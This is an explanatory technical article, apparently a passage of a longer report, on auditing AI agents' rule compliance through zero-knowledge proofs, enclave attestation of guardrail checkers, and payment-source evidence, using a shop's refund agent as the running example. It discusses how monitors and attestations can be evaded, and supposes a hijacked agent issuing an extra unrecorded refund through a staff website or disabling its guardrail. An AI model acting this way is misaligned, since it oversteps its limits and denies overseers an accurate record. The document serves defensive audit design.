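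Gopalakrishna points out that the 2024 EU regulation on the European Digital Identity Wallet directs member states to integrate privacy-preserving technologies, such as zero-knowledge proofs. With one, a company could confirm that a customer is over 18 without learning their date of birth.

### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

The shop makes the proof and is called the prover, and the auditor checks it and is called the verifier. A proof system is complete if the verifier accepts whenever the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure. It is sound if even a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything they saw without knowing the secret, since this means they learned only that the statement is true.

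Soundness and zero knowledge seem to conflict, but a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr has both. Gopalakrishna works through it with small numbers. The prover has a secret number, 7, and has published 2^7 = 128, or rather the remainder that 128 leaves when divided by 23, which is 13. The prover now shows that they know the secret:

1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
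2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so the prover sends only the remainder of 38 after division by 11, which is 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2^5 and 8 × 13^5 leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 9, so the verifier accepts.

The answer doesn't give away the 7 because the verifier doesn't know the random 3 that the prover added. (With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 11 possibilities. Real systems use numbers of about 75 digits.)

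Someone who knows the challenge in advance can fake this exchange without the secret by choosing the final answer first and working backward to a first message that makes the check succeed. In a real exchange, the prover must send the first message before seeing the challenge, so a cheat would have to guess the challenge, which is practically impossible with large numbers. The verifier can use the same method alone to produce as many valid-looking records as they like, so they can't learn anything about the secret from a genuine record.

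The two sides don't have to be online at the same time. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover computes the challenge by hashing the statement and the first message. The prover can't predict the hash, so working backward still fails.

### Proving that the refund is at most 500 euros

The salted hashes in the shop's Merkle tree hide the amount, but nobody can do arithmetic with them. For that the shop needs a Pedersen commitment:

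C = *v*·G + *r*·H

Here *v* is the amount and *r* is a random number that hides it, as a salt does. G and H are two public points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Nobody should know how many times G has to be added to itself to give H, because a shop that knew this number could open the commitment to a different amount.

The proof for the refund has three steps:

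1. The shop commits to *v* = 18,450 and sends C.
2. The auditor computes 50,000·G − C. The result equals 31,550·G − *r*·H, which is a commitment to 31,550, the amount left under the limit. The auditor doesn't learn that number.
3. The shop proves that both committed numbers lie between 0 and 65,535, the range of a 16-bit number.

A simple way to do the third step is to write each number in binary. The amount is 16,384 + 2,048 + 16 + 2, so four of its 16 bits are 1. The shop commits to each bit and uses an extension of Schnorr's protocol to prove that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The auditor multiplies the bit commitments by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, adds them up and checks that the sum equals C. The largest number 16 bits can represent is 65,535.

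Both range proofs are necessary, as three possible amounts show:

| Hidden amount | 50,000 minus the amount | Is the amount in range? | Is the difference in range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,450 | 31,550 | Yes | Yes |
| 60,000 | −10,000 | Yes | No |
| −5,000 | 55,000 | No | Yes |

If the shop proved only that the amount was in range, a refund of 600 euros would pass. If it proved only that the difference was in range, a refund of −50 euros would pass, and a payment system might treat that as a charge. The range check on the amount rejects the negative refund because the arithmetic has no negative numbers and turns −5,000 cents into a number of about 75 digits, which doesn't fit into 16 bits.

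The shop can tie the proof to the original record by storing C in the Merkle tree as the value of the amount field. The root the auditor already holds then fixes which amount the proof is about.

### Stopping the shop from using a proof twice

A valid proof is just data, so the shop could copy it and answer every request with the same proof about one small refund.

To prevent this, the auditor sends a nonce, a random value that nobody has used before, and the shop includes it in the hash that produces the challenge. The hash also covers a reference to the specific refund, the rule's name and version, and the identities of both parties. If any of these changes, the challenge changes and the old proof fails. The nonce stops the shop from resending yesterday's proof. The refund's reference stops it from requesting a nonce for a small refund and attaching the resulting proof to a large one. If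 the shop lowers its limit, the new version number invalidates proofs made under the old limit.

Several proofs together can also reveal more than any one alone. If the auditor could choose a new limit each time and treat a missing proof as a "no", they could halve the range with each question and find the exact amount in at most 16 questions. The two sides should therefore agree on the rules beforehand.

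### A working gateway and its measurements

Gopalakrishna built such a system in 2026 for agents that work in different departments of the same company. The company's governance team signs each rule and puts it in a registry, so that a hijacked agent can't raise the limit by writing its own rule. A proof program runs next to the private data. A gateway with no language model issues the nonces, checks the proofs and keeps a hash-chained log of the results without the private values. If the shop's payment system accepted refund calls only through such a gateway, a call without a valid proof would fail.

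MCP has no place for a proof in a tool call, so Gopalakrishna added an attachment to carry it. The same attachment works with Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. Both protocols would need an extension to make the attachment standard.

The system uses Bulletproofs, a method that makes range proofs much shorter than a separate proof for each bit. These are the median results on one virtual processor:

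| Range statement | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms |
| 32 bits | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms |
| 64 bits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |

With the simpler bit-by-bit method, a 32-bit proof took 749 milliseconds and 28.3 kilobytes.

Gopalakrishna reports that a 32-bit threshold rule takes 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 to verify, with a 608-byte proof, but these figures cover only one of the two range statements that a threshold rule needs. Two separate proofs would take about 12.4 milliseconds to make and 2 to verify, and would total 1,216 bytes. The shop could also combine both statements in one proof, which would be 672 bytes according to the Bulletproofs size formula. Gopalakrishna doesn't report measurements for a pair of 32-bit statements.

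Even with the correction, such proofs are fast enough for an agent to make before each call. The refund rule needs only two 16-bit statements, and proving them separately takes about 6.6 milliseconds in total. At 3,000 refunds a day, that is about 20 seconds of computing.

Gopalakrishna also ran eleven attack experiments, and the system behaved as intended in all of them. It rejected proofs with an altered bit, proofs replayed with a different nonce or rule version, and rules that the governance team hadn't signed. An edit to an old log entry broke the hash chain. In one experiment, a dishonest prover committed to a "bit" with the value 2, which would let a number exceed its range, but all 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof for it failed. In tests over a live connection, the system also refused a valid proof attached to the wrong order and a call with no proof.

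These experiments test the software against attacks its own developer thought of. Gopalakrishna calls the forgery test a sanity check and bases the soundness claim on the published mathematics behind the proofs. An independent attacker might still find a mistake in the code.

### Aegis, an earlier proposal tested in simulation

Gopalakrishna credits Adapala and Alugubelly's *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) with the idea of proving that an agent's private data complies with a policy. Their design uses Halo2, a general proof system that can handle any rule written as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed set of additions and multiplications. For example, an agent may log data only if its clearance level minus the data's classification level is at least zero, the same subtraction as in the refund proof. But both levels are public in this example, so anyone could compare them without a proof.

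Adapala and Alugubelly report a median proof time of 2.79 seconds and no successful attacks in 20,000 trials, but both figures come from simulations that ran no real proofs. They drew the proof times from a probability distribution whose median they had set to about 2.79 seconds, so the reported median is their own input. The simulated attackers never changed their strategy in response to the system. The results are therefore little evidence of how secure or fast a real implementation would be, and the two describe their work as early-stage.

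### Look-alike fields and proofs of format

The range proof starts from a commitment to the amount alone. Sometimes the shop instead has a commitment to the whole call as a single piece of text, and must prove something about a field in it.

A tempting shortcut is to prove that the hidden text contains `amount_cents` and that the next number is at most 50,000. This call shows the problem:

```json
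{
  "order_id": "A-20417",
  "amount_cents": 75000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reason_code": "damaged_item",
  "note": "Customer expected amount_cents 18450."
}
```

The shop can point to the words in the note, and the proof passes even though the refund is 750 euros. Requiring quotation marks around the field name would stop this trick, because JSON puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string. But the shop could instead add a `details` field containing an object with its own `amount_cents`. To rule out all such look-alikes, the proof has to cover the parsing of the whole text.

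*Coral* (Angel, Celi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves a committed text follows a context-free grammar, a set of rules such as "an object is an opening brace, a list of fields and a closing brace". The rules can refer to one another, so they cover objects nested inside other objects. The prover parses the text into a tree and proves that the tree matches both the committed text and the grammar. It can then prove facts about a particular field, such as the range of the top-level amount. On a standard laptop, Coral took seconds to prove that real JSON web responses and files in other formats had been parsed correctly. That is slow compared with a range proof, but Angel and colleagues report that its proofs are small and take little computation to verify.

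A general JSON grammar accepts any JSON document, including the call above. To check the shop's schema, the proof needs a grammar written for that schema, and the auditor has to know which one it was. A grammar can capture much of what a schema requires, but some rules need additional predicates:

| Rule | Can a grammar express it? |
|---|---|
| Field names and types | Yes |
| Lists of currencies and reason codes | Yes |
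| Order number of one letter, a hyphen and five digits | Yes |
| Amount from 0 to 50,000 | Yes, as rules about digits |
| Note of at most 200 characters | Yes, but the grammar becomes long |
| Fields in any order, none repeated | Only by covering every order, 144 for the refund |
| No repeated names when any field name is allowed | No, it needs a comparison of the names |
| Refund no larger than a price elsewhere in the text | Not practically, but a subtraction and range proofs can do it |

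The fields can appear in 144 orders, 120 with the note and 24 without it. An object with ten required fields would have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so it is easier to fix the order before committing to the text.

The shop doesn't need a parsing proof if it committed to each field separately. Each leaf of the Merkle tree contains the field's name, and the note has its own leaf, so text in the note can't pass for the amount. A parsing proof is useful when the shop can't choose the form of the commitment. For example, the payment company might sign its whole response as one text, and the shop might want to prove the amount without showing the customer's name. A parsing proof is also useful when the auditor wants to know about the exact text that the payment system received, since the shop could have made a mistake when splitting that text into fields.

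### zk-MCP and guessable messages

Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, apply proofs of format to messages between agents. In their system, zk-MCP, two agents exchange ordinary MCP messages, which both can read in full but an outside auditor never receives. After the session, one of the agents sends the auditor the number of messages of each type, a hash of every message, and a proof that the counts and hashes come from the same correctly formatted messages.

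The implementation handles only a small part of what MCP allows. A message can be at most 64 bytes long and must have the form `{"type": "X"}`, where X is one of eight known types. The refund call, at about 120 characters, is too long and has the wrong form. Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how many tokens an agent used and whether its output is authentic, but the circuit they specify only checks the format, counts the types and computes the hashes.

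They claim that the auditor can't learn what the messages say because hashes are one-way. That protects only messages the auditor can't guess. The circuit computes each hash from the message and its length, with no salt. If it enforces the format as described, there are only eight possible messages, so an auditor can hash all eight and use the results to identify every message in the sequence. Extending the circuit to refund calls wouldn't solve this, because an auditor who knows the order number can guess a call that has no note.

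The system also fails its own definition of privacy. Jing and Qi define privacy as a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives a proof about one of them and must say which. The system is private if no attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. But the attacker can compute the count and hash for both messages and test the proof against each. The proof is valid only with the matching values, so the attacker wins practically every time.

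As intended, the zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the public values, but the auditor can work out the messages from those values. Adding a secret salt to each hash would stop the auditor from guessing messages. The definition would also have to require both of the attacker's messages to have the same type, since the counts are public by design.

Jing and Qi report that their system adds less than 4.14% overhead to communication, partly because the agent makes the proof after the session. The system depends on a trusted setup, in which someone generates its public parameters and must then destroy the secret values behind them. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. Bulletproofs doesn't need a trusted setup.

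### What it costs to prove a whole program or model run

An operator could also try to prove that a whole program ran correctly, which takes far more computation than range and parsing proofs about data. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can produce proofs about ordinary programs. The programs checked the user's biometric data and the agent's configuration, and then carried out three rounds of a task. Each ran in 9 to 19 milliseconds, but proving a run took 15 to 40 seconds on an Apple M1 computer, roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long. The proofs were 238 to 1,236 kilobytes in size, and verifying one took at most 93 milliseconds.

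Language models do far more computation than these programs, so researchers have built proof systems specifically for them. Gopalakrishna left model runs out of the gateway because the best system then available, zkLLM from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. As recently as March 2026, *NanoZK* reported measured proofs of complete model layers only up to a width of 128, and extrapolated to GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

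By November 2026, two systems could handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used a single graphics processor to prove runs of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The paper also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 401 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for each token.

| | Sable | FlashProve, as Solberg describes it |
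|---|---|---|
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Model's weights | An outsider could recover them after about 20,000 proofs | Hidden |
| What a proof covers | Every generated token, including random choices | By default, one token after a text of 1,024 tokens |

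Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs just to read the same text. These speeds aren't directly comparable, because the systems used different processors and prove different things.

With Sable, proving 3,000 refund conversations of 4,096 tokens each would take about 77 hours of processor time. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the shop would pay $192 a day. The auditor would receive about 424 gigabytes of proofs and need about 16 hours on one processor core to check them.

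The shop would also have to change its model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. Sable converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. In a test on Wikipedia text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. The conversion had less effect on standard tests of knowledge and math, where two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

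Sable also requires the auditor to have both the prompt and the generated text, because it proves that a committed model produced that text from that prompt. Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public and for verifiers who are allowed to see the data.

Song proposes a design that would fit a closed transcript better. The provider runs its model unchanged, and the proof covers a random sample of the computation while hidden instructions and reasoning stay secret. The proof can also cover the masks that enforce a JSON schema, so an auditor could find out whether constrained decoding was active, which they couldn't tell from the call alone.

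With the default sampling settings, however, a provider could replace almost half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Changing a refund from 18,450 to 75,000 cents takes only a few tokens. Stricter settings need more samples, and lowering the replaceable share from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's current prototype took 450 seconds of processor time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that it reveals nothing is unfinished.

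### Rules that need judgment

Even a perfect proof of a model run would show only that the model produced the refund call. The proof would be just as valid if the model had ignored the customer's request for a new lid.

To prove that the agent followed a rule, someone first has to write the rule as an exact calculation. This is easy for the limit of 50,000 cents, and a similar calculation can check a hidden reason code against a list of six. An exact calculation doesn't work for deciding whether "ok, thanks" was a confirmation or whether a note describes the damage fairly. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, and concludes that wherever a language model has to judge, the system can record the input and output but can't prove that the judgment was right.

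If customers confirm refunds with a button, nobody has to judge whether they agreed. The shop can prove that the record contains a button press for this refund and this amount without showing the amount or the customer's name. If customers confirm in conversation instead, the shop could have a second model judge whether a reply like "ok, thanks" counts as agreement, and prove that this model ran correctly. The auditor would then know what the second model concluded, but would still have to decide how far to trust its reading.

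## How can an operator prove that a check was run on a transcript nobody else sees?

The best systems for proving cryptographically that a model was run take dozens of times as long as the run. An enclave can, in a small fraction of that time, provide evidence that a check ran, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware rather than a mathematical proof.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter what runs there. Intel, AMD and Arm build enclaves into their processors. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has its own version called Nitro Enclaves, and newer Nvidia graphics processors have one for AI models.

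The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which code it loaded, using a key that is supposed to stay inside the hardware.

### From published code to a signed verdict

For the refund, the procedure could look like this:

1. The shop and the auditor agree on a checker, a program that reads a refund conversation and returns a verdict. The code is public, so the auditor can read it, build it and compute its hash.
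2. The shop loads the checker into an enclave. The hardware hashes the code as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
3. The shop gives the checker the transcript, which stays secret, and a nonce from the auditor.
4. The checker recomputes the commitment to the transcript, reads the conversation and writes its verdict.
5. The checker hashes the nonce, the commitment and the verdict together. The hardware signs this hash along with the measurement.
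6. The auditor receives the signed document, the commitment and the verdict. They verify the signature, compare the measurement with the hash from step 1, and recompute the hash from step 5.

Jin and colleagues write this as *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where a public program *f* takes a public input *x* (here, the nonce and the commitment) and a secret input *s* (the transcript) and computes a result *r* (the verdict). The signed hash is *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The measurement changes if the shop loads a more lenient checker, and *d* no longer matches if the shop edits the verdict afterward.

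The Nitro attestation compared in step 6 contains several measurements. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises verifiers to check three of them and to get Amazon's root certificate from a trusted source. The measurements may also leave out the checker's language model. The system in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) loads the model's weights after the enclave starts, because including large files in the startup image takes too much memory. The program therefore hashes the weights and includes the hash in the signed data. Otherwise, the shop could run the approved program with a different model.

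Anything the signed hash doesn't cover can be replaced. Jin and colleagues also built a version for the chat service Telegram, in which the hash covers the agent's reply but not the user's message, so a developer could present a genuine reply as the answer to another question. If the refund checker signed only "customer confirmed: yes", the shop could attach that verdict to any refund.

### Reading everything and revealing little

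Unlike a check that sees only the tool call, a checker in an enclave can look for the customer's confirmation in the conversation. It can still give the auditor only this:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A-20417",
  "customer_confirmed": "no",
  "asked_for_replacement": "yes"
}
```

The program copies the order number from the call, and the model fills in the other two fields with `yes`, `no` or `unclear`. Those two fields allow nine combinations, or about 3.2 bits, so the verdict has no room for a name or an address even if the customer's message tricks the model. A free-text explanation would help the auditor understand the verdict, but it could also include large parts of the conversation.

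If the operator includes the format check in the measured program, the auditor knows that the program validated the verdict or that constrained decoding was active.

The shop could still run the checker repeatedly and send only the verdict it likes. Suppose the model wrongly answers `yes` to a particular conversation 10% of the time. After ten independent runs, the shop has a 65% chance of at least one `yes`, with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the program can derive the model's random choices from the nonce and the commitment, so that every run gives the same answer. (Rounding differences on graphics processors can still change an occasional result.)

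### Proof-of-Guardrail

Proof-of-Guardrail, a system by Jin and colleagues, puts both the agent and the check inside the enclave, so the check runs while the agent works. They use "guardrail" to mean a filter on what an agent reads, writes or does. They used an enclave on AWS, and their agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use many tools, with GPT-5.1 as its language model.

The agent could reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave. All inputs, tool calls and outputs passed through this server, which applied the guardrail. The developer's private instructions entered the enclave after the measurement, so they stayed secret. Users on Telegram could ask the agent for an attestation of its reply.

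The researchers tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki looks up factual claims on the web.

| Task | Without an enclave | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply in the factuality test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

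Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The paper reports an average overhead of 34%, but that matches only the two rows from the safety test. The average of all four rows is about 30%. Individual times also varied widely, so the percentages are rough.

The enclave needed a computer that cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the 1.04 cents for a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in memory. That comes to $4.61 a day, or about 0.15 cents per refund for a shop with 3,000 refunds a day, before language model fees.

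The system detected every simulated attack. Besides the altered documents and replies described earlier, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, and each time the measurement didn't match. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but they didn't include an attack on the enclave itself.

### When the attested check is wrong

Llama Guard 3 performed much worse than the system that attested it. It caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and only 59% of the texts it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. It also wrongly flagged 11% of the safe texts.

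Suppose a confirmation checker had the same error rates, and customers had failed to confirm 30 of the day's 3,000 refunds. The checker would catch about 16 of the 30, miss the other 14, and flag about 327 legitimate refunds. All 3,000 attestations would still be valid. A current model would probably do better than Llama Guard 3, which dates from 2024, but the auditor needs its error rates on refund conversations to know how reliable a verdict is.

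A dishonest shop could also use the public code to find wording that gets unconfirmed refunds past the checker, then have its agent use that wording with customers. Jin and colleagues warn that their proof isn't a proof of safety, and they recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that outside researchers have thoroughly tested.

The auditor could also keep part of the check secret. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor encrypts the test code and data so that only the enclave can read them, and the public sees only their hashes. For the refund, the auditor could give the checker secret instructions so that the shop couldn't practice against them. The shop would then need protection against instructions that extract the transcript. The public part of the program could provide this by releasing only the two verdict fields.

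### What else the auditor has to trust

The measured code can have flaws. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement, because the hardware has already taken it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not executable code, after the measurement.

Outside services leave a bigger gap. In the experiments, the measured program sent the text to Llama Guard 3 on an outside company's servers, instead of running the model in the enclave, and used the result. The attestation therefore covers the program but not the model. The program can verify that it has reached the right company, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that company. The company also receives the text, which could defeat the purpose if the shop's transcripts are confidential. Even a service from the same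 cloud provider brings new risks, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) warns about Amazon's service for managing encryption keys.

Running the checker's model inside the enclave avoids this problem. *EnclaveX* (2026) presents a design that protects AI programs across CPUs and GPUs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites measurements in which Nvidia's protection reduced performance by less than 7%. But the shop can only run a model inside the enclave if it can get the model's weights. Many of the strongest models are available only as outside services, so the shop may have to choose between a better checker and a fully attested one.

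The checker also judges whatever transcript it receives, and an attestation doesn't show that the conversation took place.

Some systems use the word "attestation" for checks that no hardware signs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before the agent handles a request. In the paper's simulation, this raised the share of model swaps stopped from 0% to 100%. But the comparison runs in the same process as the rest of the simulation, and no hardware signs the result, so a dishonest operator who controlled that process could fake it. The auditor should therefore ask whose key signed the attestation.

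Even a hardware signature proves only what is running. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that a related kind of credential for running programs "authenticates the container and not the content".

### Physical access and forged attestations

Everything above assumes that nobody can extract the signing key or otherwise forge an attestation. Researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who controls the machine can sometimes do so.

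| Finding | What the attacker needs | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Physical access to the server | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| April 2026 | Administrator control of some AMD servers, but no physical access | AMD issued or scheduled fixes |
| September 2026 | Software control and brief physical access | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |

The October 2025 work compromised attestation keys on fully updated machines. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the Intel and AMD enclaves. Intel left its position on physical attacks unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists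 fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access.

The September 2026 DDRop attack could forge attestations on Intel machines and had a more limited effect on AMD machines, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The researchers said a simple software patch wasn't feasible.

Tom's Hardware reported that the April 2026 flaw let a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates for the affected processors, but these protect an auditor only if the auditor rejects machines that haven't installed them. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of an attestation depends partly on how up to date the verifier's list of accepted measurements is.

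The vendors' position is reasonable for the usual customer, who rents a server in a guarded data center and wants protection from the provider's software and staff. But in the refund audit, the auditor needs protection from the shop. If the enclave runs on a server in the shop's back office, the shop has physical access, administrator control and a motive to cheat. If it extracted the key, it could sign any measurement and any verdict, and the auditor's three checks would all pass. Few shops would extract a key to hide some wrong refunds, but a company hiding serious misconduct by its agents might.

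The auditor should therefore insist that the enclave run somewhere the shop can't reach. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that this means trusting the cloud provider to secure the hardware, as well as trusting the company that made it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at a Google data center, and argues that only these keep such an attacker from getting the keys. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon supplies both the hardware and the building. Amazon Web Services (2026) says its security chip protects against physical attacks, but this is the vendor's own claim.

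The auditor also needs evidence of where the enclave is, since an ordinary attestation identifies the code but not the machine's location. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners can use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an independent party could certify a machine's physical location.

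### Attested test results and private AI services

Schnabl and colleagues instead use enclaves to measure how well a model does on a test. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test and signs the score along with hashes of the model, test code and test data. A public log stores the result. Users can later get an attestation that a reply came from the model with that score.

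A test score tells the auditor about the model's average behavior. A refund model could get 98% of the test cases right and still have ignored this customer's request for a new lid. Proof-of-Guardrail is closer to what the refund auditor needs because it attests that a check ran on each reply. It also lets a developer change the agent without repeating the whole test.

The prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors in a Nitro enclave. It was about 110 times slower than a graphics processor running the uncompressed model. The researchers' price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors outside it and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The researchers report the second ratio as 21.7, but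 that figure compares ordinary processors outside an enclave with the graphics processor. They expect graphics processors with their own enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times.

Companies already use enclaves to offer private AI services to the public, such as Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A WhatsApp user wants to keep a message secret from Meta, so the user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything. In the refund audit, the shop already has the transcript, and the auditor checks the attestation afterward to decide whether to believe the verdict.

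Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection so that a user verifies a genuine server but encrypts the data for a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private service was among those affected. A shop that sends its transcripts to a cloud enclave could be exposed in the same way. Redirecting the connection wouldn't by itself let the attacker forge a verdict, because the hardware's signature covers the verdict's hash.

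### Choosing between an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof

The choice depends mostly on whether someone can write the rule as an exact calculation, and on who controls the machine.

| What the auditor wants to know | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hidden amount at most 50,000 cents? | Zero-knowledge proof | It takes about 7 milliseconds and needs no trusted hardware |
| Does a hidden document have the right form? | Either | A parsing proof takes seconds; an enclave is faster but adds hardware to trust |
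| Did the customer confirm in the conversation? | Enclave at an outside provider | A language model has to read the text, and proving its run is expensive |
| The same question, when only the shop's own server is available | Zero-knowledge proof of the model run, if affordable | The shop could tamper with an enclave |

For the third question, an enclave on a graphics processor costs little more than running the checker normally, and it keeps the text hidden. Solberg's proofs would cost the shop far more, at $192 a day, and require the auditor to see the text.

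The two methods also fail differently. The shop can make a zero-knowledge proof on its own computer, so the transcript never has to leave the shop. If someone breaks an enclave on the shop's own server, the auditor may receive false verdicts, but no outsider learns anything new about the customers. If the enclave is at a cloud provider, a break may also leak the transcripts.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. An auditor who required matching results from all the hardware would be harder to deceive, but a flaw in any one enclave could expose the transcript.

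The shop could use a range proof to show that the amount is within the limit, and an attested checker only to check that the customer confirmed. If someone later forged an attestation, the auditor could no longer rely on the verdict about the conversation, but the proof about the committed amount would still hold.

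## How does the overseer know that the record is true and complete?

Suppose the payment company paid the customer 81,450 cents for the cracked lid, but the shop commits to 18,450. A faulty program may have swapped two digits, or someone may want to hide a refund over the limit. The commitment opens correctly, and the range proof passes because 18,450 is below 50,000. An enclave can also correctly attest that the approved checker read the conversation. None of this evidence shows how much money left the shop's account.

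Now suppose the record of the 18,450 cents is accurate, but the agent also logged in to the payment company's website for staff and sent the customer another 18,450 cents. That website doesn't write to the shop's record, so the receipts the auditor sees are all genuine, but there is none for the second payment.

The false amount is a failure of source integrity, the property that a recorded or committed value equals the value in the system it came from. The missing refund is a failure of completeness, the property that no relevant action is missing from the record. The auditor can check source integrity by comparing an entry in the record with the payment company's data. To check completeness, the auditor has to start from the payment company's data and look for matching entries, because the missing refund has no entry to start from.

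### Evidence from the payment company

The simplest remedy for false values is for the payment company to sign a record of each payout, as in the SD-JWT example. The shop can't produce a signed record for 18,450 cents if the company only signed one for 81,450. The record needs to state what the company paid, because a signed request would only show what the shop asked for.

Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proof-generating program next to the source system, which signs the commitment, so that the agent never handles the amount. For the refund, the payment company would commit to 81,450, and the shop could not obtain a valid proof that the amount is at most 50,000.

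Alternatively, the source can send the agent the value with a signature that covers both the value and the random number used in the commitment. Gopalakrishna considers this less secure because the agent sees the value, but says it requires no changes to the source system. That is true only if the source already signs its data. Otherwise, the payment company would have to add signing.

Either way, the amount has to come from a source outside the shop's control, because the shop can change an amount in its own database before it is signed. Gopalakrishna assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the keys that sign the rules, but an outside auditor who suspects the shop can't assume that.

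### Proving what a web server sent

If the payment company won't sign anything, the shop can still log in and look up the refund. But a screenshot of the page is easy to forge, and so is a saved copy of the encrypted connection. Web connections use the TLS protocol, in which the server signs part of the opening handshake but not the data that follows. The shop and the server protect that data with shared secret keys, one to encrypt each message and another to produce a tag that shows nobody has altered it. Because the shop has both keys, it can write a false reply and give it a valid tag.

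Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solved this without any change to the server. In their protocol, the shop and the auditor act together as a single client:

1. **Handshake.** The server sends a signed, one-time public key. The shop and the auditor each pick a secret number and compute a public key from it. The shop sends the server the sum of the two public keys, which looks like an ordinary client's key.
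2. **Splitting the key.** The shop and the auditor now each hold a share of the secret that the server computes. They derive the session keys from these shares by two-party computation, a method that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The shop gets the encryption key, but each side gets only a share of the key for the tags.
3. **Request.** They jointly compute the tag for the shop's request. The shop encrypts the request and sends it. The auditor doesn't see the shop's password.
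4. **Commitment.** The shop receives the encrypted reply and forwards it to the auditor. This commits the shop to the reply before it is able to forge a tag.
5. **Release.** The auditor reveals their share of the tag key, and the shop checks the reply's tags. The shop could now forge tags, but the auditor already has the reply.
6. **Proof.** The shop reveals selected parts of the reply, or proves a statement about them in zero knowledge.

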